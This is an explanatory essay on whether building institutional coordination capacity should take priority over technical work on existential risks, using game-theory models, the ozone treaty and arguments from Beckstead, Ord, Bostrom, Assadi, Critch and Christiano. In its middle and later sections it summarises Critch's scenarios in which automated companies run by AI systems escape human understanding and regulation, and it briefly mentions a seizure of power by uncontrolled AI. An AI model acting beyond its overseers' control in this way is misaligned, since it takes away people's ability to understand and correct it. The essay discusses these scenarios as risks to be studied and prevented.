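# Measuring institutional coordination capacity for long-run risks

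## What is coordination capacity, and what would it mean for it to grow?

Coordination capacity is the ability of the relevant actors to notice a shared danger, agree on a response, carry it out and keep to it in the time available. Depending on the danger, these actors may be states, companies, laboratories or public agencies. They work mostly through institutions, which here means lasting sets of rules or organisations that shape what many actors do, such as treaties, health agencies and industry standards.

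Long-run risks are dangers whose effects could last for many generations. The most extreme are existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), a working paper from the Global Priorities Institute, says that people generally neglect how present actions might affect civilisation hundreds or thousands of years ahead, and lists climate change and nuclear waste as the only exceptions. This claim is an impression rather than a measured result.

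Some writers on the long-term future think that building coordination capacity matters more than technical work, meaning research or engineering aimed directly at one danger. Examples of technical work include vaccine design and AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. These writers assume that people who share an interest in avoiding a disaster can still fail to avoid it. Game theory has two simple models of how this happens, and the remedy is different in each.

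### Two ways to fail

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. The payoffs below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Each cell lists hunter A's payoff first, then hunter B's.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

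If A is sure that B will stay, A should stay too, and get 4 instead of 3. Neither hunter gains by cheating if the other stays, but the hunt can fail if they doubt each other. Let p be the probability A assigns to B staying. Hunting stag is then worth 4p to A on average, while a hare is worth 3 whatever B does, so A should stay only if p is above 3/4. If A has no idea what B will do and treats the two possibilities as equally likely, the stag is worth only 2 on average, so A goes after the hare. B reasons the same way, and both get 3.

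More players make this worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lake that a single polluter would spoil. Suppose eleven households live around it, with payoffs like the hunters', and each thinks every one of the other ten is 95% likely to keep the water clean. If the ten decide independently, the chance that none of them pollutes is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. That is below the 3/4 needed to make restraint worthwhile, so the households can still foul the lake even though they all want it clean and trust each other quite a lot. Restraint would be worthwhile only if each neighbour were at least about 97% likely to keep the water clean.

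The prisoner's dilemma looks similar and behaves differently. Aggarwal and Dupont, in *Collaboration and coordination in the global political economy*, a textbook chapter, rank the four outcomes for each player from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Here are their numbers, with two countries and a harmful chemical in place of the usual two prisoners:

| | B stops production | B keeps producing |
| --- | --- | --- |
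| A stops production | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A keeps producing | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B stops producing, A gets 3 by stopping too and 4 by carrying on. If B carries on, A gets 1 by stopping and 2 by carrying on. A therefore does better by carrying on, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both carry on and get 2 each, although both would prefer to stop and get 3 each. Trust doesn't help, because a country that is certain its neighbour will stop still gains by carrying on, whereas a hunter who is certain of his partner has no reason to leave.

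### What an institution has to supply

In a stag hunt, an institution has to assure its members that the others will cooperate. It can publish who has committed to what, let members see that the others are ready, or pool money so that poor members can take part. Aggarwal and Dupont describe this role as enabling an outcome that is stable once the parties reach it. Their example is the International Monetary Fund, which uses all its members' subscriptions to offer developing countries cheap credit. In terms of the first table, the institution has to raise p above 3/4, which doesn't require punishment.

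In a prisoner's dilemma the institution has to change the payoffs. Suppose the ranks in the second table are amounts of money, inspectors catch a cheat with probability d, and a cheat who is caught pays a penalty f. Cheating is then worth 4 − df on average, against 3 for restraint, if the other party restrains itself, and 2 − df against 1 if the other party cheats. In both cases restraint is the better choice once df is greater than 1. A penalty of 2 is enough if inspectors catch more than half of all cheats but not if they catch a third, and no penalty works if they catch none.

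Repeated interaction can stand in for a formal penalty. Suppose the two countries meet again after each round with probability δ, and each stops cooperating for good after one betrayal. Steady restraint is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total, and a betrayal is worth 4 now plus 2δ/(1 − δ) later. Restraint is worth at least as much as betrayal if δ is at least 1/2. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of spy satellites. Each side may leave the other's alone because it expects retaliation in kind. Monitoring matters here too, because each side has to be able to see what the other did. Aggarwal and Dupont point out that the prospect of meeting again does nothing for cooperation where an actor can't tell whether its partner defected last time.

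Political scientists have drawn a similar distinction for decades, though their terms can mislead. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, used "coordination" only for cases where the parties mostly want to avoid a bad clash and where a convention, once in place, enforces itself. He used "collaboration" for cases where the parties are tempted to cheat, which require ways to monitor them and make them comply. "Coordination capacity" covers both. Martin (1992), in *Interests, power, and multilateralism*, argued that multilateral organisation may be an efficient answer to coordination problems but will not be one to collaboration problems. If she is right, another multilateral forum would help with some risks and make little difference to others, so the distinction matters for anyone counting institutions.

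### Four stages

Real cases are seldom purely one game or the other, and Fearon argues that sorting them this way misdescribes what governments face. A treaty on arms, trade or pollution can nearly always be written in many ways. All the parties may prefer any of these versions to no treaty and still disagree about which is best, and each may hide how little it would settle for. So they first have to bargain over terms, and then they face a prisoner's dilemma when they have to implement, monitor and enforce the deal.

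Fearon's sequence starts with governments that already know they have a problem. For long-run risks that can't be taken for granted, so coordination capacity needs an earlier stage as well, which makes four:

- **Detection**: the actors notice the danger and come to accept that it is real.
- **Agreement**: they settle on a response and on who bears which costs.
- **Implementation**: they do what they agreed to do.
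- **Verification**: others check that each party is keeping the agreement, so that cheating has consequences.

The ozone layer makes a convenient example, and the dates here are Aggarwal and Dupont's. By the early 1970s scientists had begun to argue that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which industry used in coolants, aerosols and solvents, could damage the layer of the atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet radiation. A scientific consensus was forming by the early 1980s. That was detection, and it took about a decade. Agreement came in two steps. Twenty countries signed a treaty in Vienna in 1985, and in 1987 governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol, after hard bargaining in which the United States, the European side and the developing countries held sharply different positions. Developing countries won the right to go on producing CFCs for considerably longer than rich ones. Implementation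 then meant actual cuts in production, on those different timetables. Verification was necessary because every country enjoys a repaired ozone layer whether or not it has paid for the repair, which gives each a reason to let the others do the cutting. (How well the protocol worked is a separate matter, and a good test case for judging treaties.)

One reason to treat the stages separately is that failure at any one of them can make the whole effort fail. Suppose, for illustration, that a group of countries has a 90% chance of getting through each of the first three stages and a 30% chance at verification. If the stages are independent, the chance of getting through all four is about 22%. Perfect detection would raise that to 24%, while doubling the chance at verification would raise it to 44%. An improvement in coordination capacity could therefore have a large or trivial effect depending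 on the stage at which it occurs, and an average over the stages would hide the difference.

The same organisation can also be good at one stage and poor at another, so a single grade for it would hide the difference. Aggarwal and Dupont judge that the World Trade Organization and its predecessor did a lot to enforce trade rules but had a less convincing record when members disagreed over who should gain what.

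The stages also affect one another. Fearon's model accepts the earlier view that agreements are easier to enforce when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, because the threat of future retaliation deters cheating. But the same expectation can delay or prevent agreement, because each state has more reason to hold out for better terms when the deal will last. A reform that makes treaties more durable could therefore strengthen the last two stages and weaken the second. This trade-off is more likely to be worthwhile when a danger leaves plenty of time to reach agreement.

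### Capacity, activity and results

Capacity is what actors would manage if a danger arose, so it is mostly invisible in ordinary times. People can observe inputs, outputs and outcomes. Inputs are resources and rules, such as budgets, staff and legal powers. Outputs are decisions and actions, and outcomes are the resulting changes in the world. In the ozone case, research money and negotiating staff were inputs, limits on CFC production were outputs, and the outcomes that mattered were the state of the ozone layer and the number of people who got skin cancer. A treaty is an output of the agreement stage and an input to implementation, which is one reason people can disagree about how much has been achieved when one is signed.

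Activity, such as meetings held or signatures collected, is the easiest of these things to count but a poor measure of capacity. Governments may meet more often because they work well together or because they are stuck. Fearon's account implies that long negotiations could even mean that governments expect the eventual deal to hold and are therefore bargaining harder over its terms. Signatures are also unreliable because a government can sign a promise that it has no means of carrying out or that nobody will check.

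Results are a misleading measure for a different reason. The goal is fewer deaths, but deaths depend on the danger as well as on the response. A decade may pass without a pandemic even if health agencies did nothing to prevent one, and an unusually dangerous pathogen may kill many people even in countries whose agencies are better than ever. Results are almost useless for existential risks, because nobody would survive the decisive failure to record it.

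Coordination capacity can reasonably be said to have grown if the same actors, facing a danger as hard as before, would get through the four stages sooner or more reliably. Nobody sees the earlier and later responses to the same danger side by side, so any evidence of growth has to be indirect.

The words "in the time available" mean that capacity can grow and still fall behind the risks. The Montreal Protocol came roughly fifteen years after the first warnings about CFCs, and ozone loss was slow enough to permit that delay. Suppose governments learn to do the same in ten years, but the dangers they face become critical in five. They would have improved by the standard just given, yet they would now act too late. Reports that capacity is rising and that it is falling behind may therefore both be right, so it's worth asking whether a given indicator measures capacity itself or capacity relative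 to the risks.

### Broad and targeted work

Whether to invest in capacity at all is part of an older question about how to influence the very long-run future. The philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013) asked whether people who want to do this should concentrate on particular challenges that humanity will face or on humanity's general ability to deal with whatever comes. He raised the question in *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, a talk at a weekend retreat of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and called his thoughts preliminary. He had listed the distinction among the key concepts of his doctoral dissertation two months earlier, but he compared the two approaches in the talk.

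Broad work improves the general ability to handle many problems, while targeted work addresses one. The EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, a reference page on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, distinguishes two things that the terms tend to conflate: how many causal paths lead from an action to its intended benefit, and how many steps each path has. Promoting peace could lower existential risk along countless paths, all of them long. Handing out bed nets saves lives along one short path, in which someone distributes the net, someone hangs it up, and the mosquito can't bite. Some people in the movement therefore use "broad" and "narrow" only for the number of paths, and "direct" and "indirect" for the number of steps. A campaign for a treaty on a single pathogen, for example, would be both narrow and indirect.

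That example also shows that choosing between institutions and technical work is different from choosing between broad and targeted work. The Montreal Protocol was an institution with one target, while a laboratory method that speeds up vaccine design for any virus is technical and fairly broad. The case for putting coordination first is strongest where institution-building is also broad, so that a habit of sharing data or a trusted inspectorate developed for one danger can be used for the next. How much capacity carries over is an empirical question. If very little does, there may be no general coordination capacity, only separate capacities to handle ozone, influenza, or missiles.

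Two questions remain open. The first is whether building coordination capacity deserves priority over direct work on particular dangers. The second is whether anyone could observe capacity growing or shrinking, since its most important tests are rare and some can happen only once. The second question affects the first because funders need to observe changes in capacity to tell whether their money is increasing it.

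## Why might building institutions matter more than direct technical work?

At least four arguments favour prioritising coordination capacity over technical work. They are largely independent, so one can fail without undermining the others. All four hold only if deliberate effort can improve institutions, but some require much more improvement than others.

### One institution, many dangers

A working institution can help with many dangers, including ones nobody has thought of yet. *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead, 2013) lists a better political system, better education and better science among broad ways to improve the long-run future. Beckstead considers broad methods partly because it is very hard to predict which events will redirect history. He writes that people could see that the framing of the US Constitution mattered, but it would have been hard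 to specify beforehand which concrete measures to take. If we can't predict what will matter, we may do better to strengthen the people who will have to deal with it.

He supports this with a story about a man in 1500 who reads a novel featuring a telephone and wants future people to communicate quickly over long distances. Drafting telephone designs would waste his time, but becoming a teacher or defending science against its opponents might help. Brian Tomasik makes a similar argument, cited alongside this one on the EA Forum page on broad and narrow interventions. He thinks an altruist in 1800 would almost certainly have picked the wrong specific issue but might have guessed right about peace and cooperative institutions. Both writers chose their examples knowing how history turned out, which makes the broad options look safer than they would have looked at the time. The philosopher Toby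 Ord also doubts that the comparison applies today, because most existential risk now comes from technologies developed since the middle of the twentieth century, and people today can name those dangers and work on them.

The Covid-19 pandemic is a more recent case. Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, report that New Zealand's pandemic plans concentrated on influenza, although experts had warned about coronaviruses after the earlier SARS outbreak. Decision makers had not considered border closure and managed quarantine, which proved to be the most effective measures. Boyd and Wilson want governments to plan for harmful conditions, such as obscured sunlight or electrical failure, whatever their cause. A plan for feeding people without normal sunlight would be useful after a nuclear war, a huge volcanic eruption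 or an asteroid strike. Boyd and Wilson also want one central body to look at extreme risks as a set, because every department thinks its own risks are important and none can compare them all. New Zealand's experience is good evidence that narrow plans miss things, but weaker evidence that a central body would have caught them.

How effective does broad work have to be to win? Suppose humanity faces several separate existential risks this century, with probabilities R1, R2 and so on, all small enough to add up without much error. A targeted programme cuts R1 by a fraction t. A broad programme that costs the same cuts every risk by a fraction b. The reductions in total risk are:

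- targeted work: t × R1
- broad work: b × (R1 + R2 + …)

Broad work wins when b/t is greater than R1 divided by the sum of all the risks. Put R1 at 10% and the others at 5% in total. The ratio is then 10/15, so b must exceed two-thirds of t. If a given budget could cut the largest risk by 30%, taking 3 percentage points off the total, the same budget spent on institutions would have to cut every risk by more than 20%. (Treating the risks as independent events instead of adding them gives a total of about 14.5% and hardly moves the break-even point.)

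This threshold is high because one risk dominates. With ten risks of 1.5% each, b would only have to exceed a tenth of t. Unforeseen dangers also lower the threshold, since nobody can target them. Adding 5 percentage points of unknown risk to the original example lowers it from two-thirds of t to half of t.

The total of 15% in this example is close to Ord's own estimate. According to *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, an interview by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he puts the chance of catastrophe this century at 1 in 6. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his caveat that readers should treat his figures as showing only the right order of magnitude. Errors of that size would greatly change how large b must be relative to t. If R1 were 3% instead of 10%, with the other risks still totalling 5%, b would have to exceed only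 three-eighths of t. If R1 stayed at 10% and the others totalled 1%, b would have to exceed ten-elevenths of t.

Using the same b for every risk also favors broad work. If a new institution reduces the smaller risks but not the largest one, it has to cut the smaller risks by more than twice t to outperform direct work, which is impossible if t is above 50%.

So the breadth argument works only if effort can change institutions a great deal, at least when one danger is much larger than the rest. This is a demanding condition, because a budget that might transform a small research field might make no visible difference to a system of government. Beckstead doesn't claim to know the value of b, and writes that no one knows how broad or narrow the best ways of shaping the far future are, which he calls a major gap in knowledge. Wiblin (2016), in *Making Sense of Long-Term Indirect Effects*, named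 both targeted work on existential risk and the promotion of peace and wisdom as the most promising options, without choosing between them.

Beckstead has another reason to care about institutions, which is how long their effects can last. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, so the most obvious benefit of his work was that people got light bulbs sooner. The US Constitution could easily have been a different document, and it is now hard to change. By this reasoning, a technical result that someone else would soon have found is worth only the time it saves, while a well-designed institution might go on doing good for centuries. (The time saved can be worth a great deal if the danger would otherwise have arrived first.)

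People disagree about whether such effects last. *Beyond Existential Risk*, an article from the research group Forethought, disputes the view that the effects of everything except reducing existential risk will fade over time, arguing that values and institutions might become locked in this century. Davidmanheim (2025), in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, thinks that improving the quality of the long-run future is much harder than reducing existential risk, partly because there is so little evidence about which interventions work. That doubt weakens the case for institutions meant to improve an already safe future more than the case for institutions meant to keep people alive.

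Lasting protection also matters for survival. *What is existential security?*, a commentary on Ord's ideas, explains that even a very low yearly risk practically guarantees eventual catastrophe if it never falls. At a risk of 1 in 6 per century, humanity would have about a 48% chance of surviving four centuries and a 16% chance of surviving ten. A technical fix can remove one danger from that total, but keeping the total low requires enough coordination capacity to deal with new dangers as they appear.

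### Risk factors

Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) distinguishes the dangers that could destroy humanity's future from risk factors, which are conditions that make such a catastrophe more likely. War between great powers is a risk factor. Most wars would leave humanity's long-run prospects intact, but this kind could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons, and it would make cooperation on everything else harder. Security factors make catastrophe less likely. If the case for institutions is right, coordination capacity is a security factor, and its contribution can be described without going through the dangers one at a time.

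The size of a factor is a difference between two probabilities. Let X be an existential catastrophe and f the factor:

size of f = P(X, with f at its current level) − P(X, with f at its best achievable level)

If the current probability of X is Ord's 1 in 6, and the best achievable coordination would lower it to 1 in 7 (a figure chosen purely for illustration), the difference is 1/42, or about 2.4 percentage points. Expressed as in the break-even sum, this is a cut of about 14% in the total risk. A targeted programme with the same cost would match it by cutting the largest risk by about 21%, if that risk made up two-thirds of the total.

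This measure captures effects that a list of separate dangers can miss. A breakdown in relations between governments may never appear on such a list, because it doesn't kill anyone directly, but it could raise the probability of nearly everything on the list. The measure also lets researchers compare a risk factor with a particular danger, since both are measured in percentage points of existential risk.

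The points of risk reduction credited to coordination and to technical work shouldn't be added together, because they can overlap. Suppose that 3 points of risk come from a single scenario in which a war leads someone to release an engineered virus. Preventing the war would remove all 3 points, and so would a technical defence that stopped the virus. Each gets credit for 3 points, but doing both still removes only 3. The figures for coordination and technical work can therefore be equally large, and they can't be used on their own to decide which should come first.

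The argument's weak point is that Ord's measure gives the gain from moving the factor to its "best achievable" level, which is different from the gain a realistic programme would produce. If a new agency moved the world 1% of the way from current coordination to the best achievable, and risk fell in proportion, the gain in the example would be about 0.024 points. A technical programme could then be the better choice even if it dealt with a much smaller problem. The risk-factor argument can therefore show that coordination is important without showing that it's tractable. Using the measure to set priorities also requires an estimate of how far a given amount of effort would shift the factor.

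### Getting solutions used

A technical solution protects people only if the relevant actors adopt it. Suppose there is a 0.5 probability that researchers find a solution to a danger in time, and a 0.2 probability that the relevant actors adopt it if it exists. The probability of being protected is then 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. Adding 0.1 to the probability of finding a solution raises this to 0.12, adding 0.1 to the probability of adoption raises it to 0.15, and adding 0.1 to both raises it to 0.18.

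| | Solution exists | Actors adopt it, if it exists | Chance of protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| More technical work | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| More work on adoption | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |

Work on adoption gains 0.05 and technical work gains 0.02, so adoption work gains more per dollar as long as it costs less than two and a half times as much. The gain from raising either probability by a point is proportional to the other probability, so if both are equally easy to raise, it is better to work on the lower one. If the starting numbers were swapped, so that a solution was unlikely but everyone would probably adopt it, technical work would be better by the same margin. Each kind of work also makes the other more valuable, so doing both gains 0.08, as the last row shows, while the separate gains add up to only 0.07.

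The calculation treats the two probabilities as separate, but often they aren't. Technical work can make a solution cheaper or easier to use as well as more likely to exist. If the extra technical work in the example also raised the chance of adoption from 0.2 to 0.26, the chance of protection would be 0.156, slightly better than the 0.15 from adoption work. So the case for institutions is strongest where even a well-engineered solution would be unattractive to the people who have to adopt it.

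Adoption can be as low as 0.2 even when most actors are willing. If one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster, then every developer has to adopt the solution, as with the households around the lake. If seven developers each have an independent 80% chance of adopting it, the chance that all seven do is only about 21%.

Competition can make companies less willing to keep people in charge. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a 2021 post by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, describes how this could happen in a world with many powerful actors. In one of its stories, companies hand more and more of their management to AI systems because those that do outcompete those that don't. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, and people lose the ability to understand or regulate what they are doing. Eventually the companies use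 up resources that humans need to survive. No single company has to want this. Critch calls the process "agent-agnostic" because if one company holds back, another takes its place, so the result is much the same whichever agents take part.

Better tools for making AI safe may not be enough on their own. Critch expects developers to release a system once it is reliable enough to benefit its own stakeholders, which is a lower standard than being safe for an economy full of such systems. A company that met the higher standard would bear the full cost, while everyone shared the benefit. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so companies would need to do more than assure each other that they will meet the standard.

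Critch doesn't conclude that technical work is useless. He says that failing to cooperate on alignment is the problem, and that solving it means being good at both cooperation and alignment. His remedies include new technologies that help people cooperate as well as talks with governments. (Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that the failures in these stories would mostly not happen if each AI system were well aligned with its own operator.)

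The adoption argument requires less of institutions than the other three. A single rule requiring one industry to use one safety method could greatly raise adoption, because it would affect every developer at once and remove the disadvantage of going first. Such a rule is institutional, but working on it is still targeted work. The argument is therefore a good reason to fund people who can get particular solutions into use, but a much weaker reason to improve institutions in general.

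### When competition itself is the danger

Critch's story involves a technical problem, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considers dangers that might have no technical fix at all. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been good for humanity or mixed, but there could be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asks what would have happened if physicists had found that anyone could make a nuclear explosion with simple, widely available materials. Nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to build, but no human planning ensured this.

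Nick Bostrom's hypothesis is that, at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States have a limited ability to stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. And people's motives vary so much that someone will be willing to use a destructive technology even if they would suffer greatly for it.

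A rough calculation shows why an ordinary level of policing might not be enough. Suppose that 800,000 people have the skills to use such a technology and that one in 100,000 of them would want to, which makes eight attackers. If the authorities have an independent 90% chance of stopping each one, which would be very good by most standards, they have about a 43% chance of stopping all eight. At 99%, that chance rises to about 92%.

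Bostrom's argument makes institutions necessary if a black ball exists, but he doesn't claim to know that one does. His argument also requires that effort can change institutions enormously before the danger appears. Those changes could do severe harm. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* connects his hypothesis with a large expansion of state capacity, especially global reach and surveillance, and describes it as a wet blanket over political liberty and technological progress. Even a small chance of catastrophe could outweigh the expected benefits of new technology, so someone who accepts the hypothesis has a reason to restrict both liberty and progress.

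Competition might also produce a bad future without destroying anyone. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is farming, which got more food from the same land than foraging did. Farming societies therefore grew larger and tended to win when the two fought over territory. Over thousands of years, nearly all foragers moved away, died or became farmers. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, and Assadi thinks most people would probably not have chosen the change if they had been able to choose. He leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be.

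He finds three conditions that could prevent such a future:

- **World government.** A government with a monopoly on force could ban practices that are profitable or militarily useful but that lead somewhere people don't want to go.
- **Strong multilateral coordination.** Separate actors could agree to ban them and enforce the ban themselves. Assadi's small-scale example is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey, where the fishers limited licences, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved along by one spot each day. They did their own monitoring and enforcement.
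- **Strong defensive advantage.** If defence were much easier than attack, a community could ignore its competitors and live as it liked. Distance once gave foragers on some remote islands this kind of protection.

Assadi finds it difficult to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future without at least one of these. Having one of them might still not be enough, so the probability that all three are absent gives a lower bound:

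P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Assadi recommends no particular numbers. With values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, chosen only to show the method, the bound is about 0.34. To get the bound below 0.05, someone who thought all three conditions equally likely at each step would have to give each a probability of at least 63%. Assadi argues that dismissing the possibility requires quite specific and confident beliefs. The formula also leaves out extinction and a seizure of power by uncontrolled AI. If those had a combined probability of 1 in 6, the bound in the example would fall from 0.34 to 0.28.

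Only two of the three conditions are institutional. The third, defensive advantage, depends on technology and geography, so a technical programme that gave defenders the advantage could in principle do the same job as a treaty. Technical work might also make treaties easier to keep. Assadi discusses reliable lie detection, methods for proving a fact about one's weapons without revealing anything else, and robots that enforce an agreement automatically. But he also gives a reason to be wary of such tools. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants to write innocent-looking nuclear inspection software that would secretly help one side cheat. The winning program changed the amount of data under analysis, so that an object with very little fissile material passed as a warhead. Expert reviewers of jointly written software might miss a trick like that, which would let one side keep more weapons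 than it had agreed to.

Assadi seriously doubts whether effort could make much difference here. He measures tractability as the probability of the bad outcome if nobody tries to prevent it, minus its probability given the best effort people could reasonably achieve. This is close to Ord's measure of a risk factor, except that Assadi includes effort in the definition. He suspects that tractability is low, because the people with most reason to worry about an evolutionary future are those who think decision makers have little power over history. If they are right, their own attempts to steer it will probably fail too.

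The change would also have to last. A world government that ruled for a million years and then broke up would have covered only a tiny fraction of the time the Earth can support life. But a bad government would be more dangerous if it lasted. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind, since it would have no rivals, and that stagnation might even make it more stable. Assadi therefore urges great caution about promoting world government and suggests that multilateral coordination may be more promising.

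## What are the main objections to putting institutions first?

Critics of putting institutions first mostly argue either that direct work does more good for the same effort or that better coordination can do harm. Few of them think coordination capacity is unimportant. In a 2021 reply to Andrew Critch, for example, Paul Christiano agreed that it plays a critical part in almost any story about existential risk, but disputed much of what Critch concluded from this.

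### Direct work can go straight to the bottleneck

In *Improving decision making in key institutions*, 80,000 Hours considers work on institutions possibly among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but doubts that it is as pressing as better-defined problems like AI safety and nuclear risk, because people disagree a lot about what to do. This is one of the clearest arguments against putting institutions first. The assessment covers forecasting, group decision methods, company governance and government reform. Most of this concerns how a single organisation makes decisions, so it is more relevant to detecting a danger than to verifying an agreement.

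Its example is someone who thinks climate change is the world's most important problem, and that governments handle it badly because people are biased towards concrete, near-term problems. This person might study how to overcome the bias, but even a technique that worked could be very hard to introduce in a way that reduced the damage from climate change. Research on the best ways to cut emissions would probably do more, because it can target whatever is holding back progress on climate change. This agrees with the break-even calculation for broad work, which sets a high bar when one risk dominates.

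80,000 Hours also responds to this objection. If nobody can put solutions into practice without better decision making, then improving it may be a necessary step. Improving decision making and reducing a risk directly are also sometimes hard to separate. Corporate governance rules that help AI developers cooperate would improve decision making, but they might also be among the best direct ways to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. The objection therefore applies much less to institutions designed for a pressing danger than to general reform.

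Critch goes further and argues that intervening on one company or AI system may be harder than changing the conditions they all work under. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* illustrates this with a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the rest keep going and the stray catches up. Someone who wants to keep one walker away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere. The analogy is limited because an industry can't change course as quickly as a dinner party. In another version of Critch's story, governments demand detailed reports from automated companies, but some countries attract those companies with looser rules, and stricter countries must relax theirs or fall behind. This pressure is a good reason to want coordination between countries, but also to expect it to be difficult.

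How much one more person could add also depends on how many already do this work. 80,000 Hours guesses that about 100 to 1,000 people work full-time on the kinds of intervention it finds most exciting, depending on how one counts. If each doubling of a field's workforce adds the same amount of progress, an extra person adds ten times as much to a field of 100 as to a field of 1,000. The value of an extra person is therefore uncertain by a factor of ten, even before considering how tractable the problem is. The estimate also leaves out the many more researchers and consultants who work on decision making in general. It also excludes people with a stake in how institutions decide things now, who may resist reform and make progress hard even in a field with few reformers.

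It may also be easier to tell what helps in direct work. Davidmanheim thinks that specific existential risks offer clear leverage points, as in biosecurity, while no single factor controls the quality of the long-run future. He finds it plausible that most attempts to steer that future would help in some possible futures and do harm in others, and that nobody would know which were more likely. One commenter, Nick Laing, largely agreed, but listed campaigns that had deliberately improved the future, including the abolition of slavery, women's suffrage, nuclear treaties and the ban on poison gas in war. Most won a concrete change in law or custom at the time. The list contains only successes, so it can't show how often such campaigns fail, but it does suggest that institutional work can be specific and that campaigns for a particular rule may have their own leverage points.

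### Cheaper safety needs less coordination

Christiano's main reply to Critch was that technical progress can reduce the need for coordination. In Critch's stories, companies come to depend on AI systems that don't do what their operators want. Christiano argued that this happens because the companies trade alignment off against other goals. If research makes an aligned system nearly as cheap and capable as a misaligned one, companies give up less by choosing it.

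The two countries making a harmful chemical show how much a new technology could reduce the need for enforcement. Each gained 1 by cheating, so a penalty of 2 deterred them only if inspectors caught more than half of all cheats. Suppose chemists invent a substitute that makes stopping cheaper by 0.6 for each country. The gain from cheating falls to 0.4, and the same penalty deters cheating if inspectors catch just over a fifth of cheats. If the substitute saves more than 1, cheating leaves a country worse off even without a penalty, and the agreement needs no inspectors.

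Whether this carries over to AI depends on what developers do with the effort that easier alignment saves them. If Critch is right that they stop working on alignment once a system is reliable enough for their own stakeholders, easier alignment lets them reach that standard sooner, and the systems they release are hardly any safer. Christiano saw a tension in Critch's argument. Critch had written earlier that reliability matters so much in decisions to release a technology that it could roughly be treated as the only factor, which would give companies every reason to do the alignment work anyway. Yet the companies in his story choose less reliably aligned systems because those systems can do more. Critch answered that he had meant reliability above a certain threshold, and that companies have no reason to improve it further after that.

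They left open whether developers stop making systems safer once they reach a threshold or weigh safety against cost at every level of safety. Critch pointed out that much of the relevant information about companies' policies and plans is confidential. But the question is factual, and the answer matters. If developers stop at a threshold, institutions have to raise it. If they keep weighing safety against cost, technical researchers can make systems safer without anyone's agreement.

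In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano considered a world where people have delegated a lot of their thinking to AI systems that aren't doing what they want. Opting out of using them could be a very hard coordination problem, because people might have no comparably efficient way to get things done. On this view, technical work is valuable partly because it could save people from ever having to solve that problem.

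Critch and Christiano ended up closer together than their opening positions suggest. Critch held that people need to be good at both cooperation and alignment, and Christiano replied that they were broadly on the same page. They still disagreed about marginal value, meaning how much good the next researcher would do in each field, given the work already under way. Christiano had concluded that general abilities such as coordination typically look less cost-effective than alignment research if the only goal is aligned AI, but that their usefulness for many other problems adds a great deal to their value. Someone who accepts both points could still favour either field, depending on how much of the total risk comes from AI.

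They also disagreed about how to work on coordination. Although Christiano was defending technical research, he thought that people who want to improve coordination should generally work on existing human institutions. He rated this above multi-agent reinforcement learning, which studies how several learning systems behave together, and above computational social choice, which studies ways of combining many people's preferences. Critch thought Christiano was underestimating technical work. He gave the example of smart contracts, programs on a shared digital ledger that carry out agreements automatically, which he saw as a technical insight that was already changing how people cooperate. A researcher could therefore accept Critch's case for coordination and still do technical work.

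### Institutions are slow

80,000 Hours says that perhaps the main concern about this area is how hard it is to achieve change in practice. New methods take effort now and may challenge people who benefit from the current arrangements, while the benefits of the methods are often abstract or distant.

Forecasting is a good test because some of its methods work. In 1988, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts to estimate the chances of events up to five years ahead, and they often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance. His later team won a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency launched in 2011. The team found that some people forecast unusually well, and that their pooled predictions tended to beat even the best individual's. Yet 80,000 Hours says that nobody knows much about how far such methods improve decisions inside large institutions.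 Two decades after economists proposed prediction markets, where people bet on future events, many important topics still had none. 80,000 Hours says this could be evidence against the markets, though it also blames American gambling law.

One objection to the adoption argument for institutions is that better ways of making decisions also have to be adopted. If a method would prevent one in five bad decisions at an agency but has only a 5% chance of being adopted there, it prevents one in a hundred on average. People who expect companies to ignore a good safety technique should also expect ministries to ignore a good forecasting technique.

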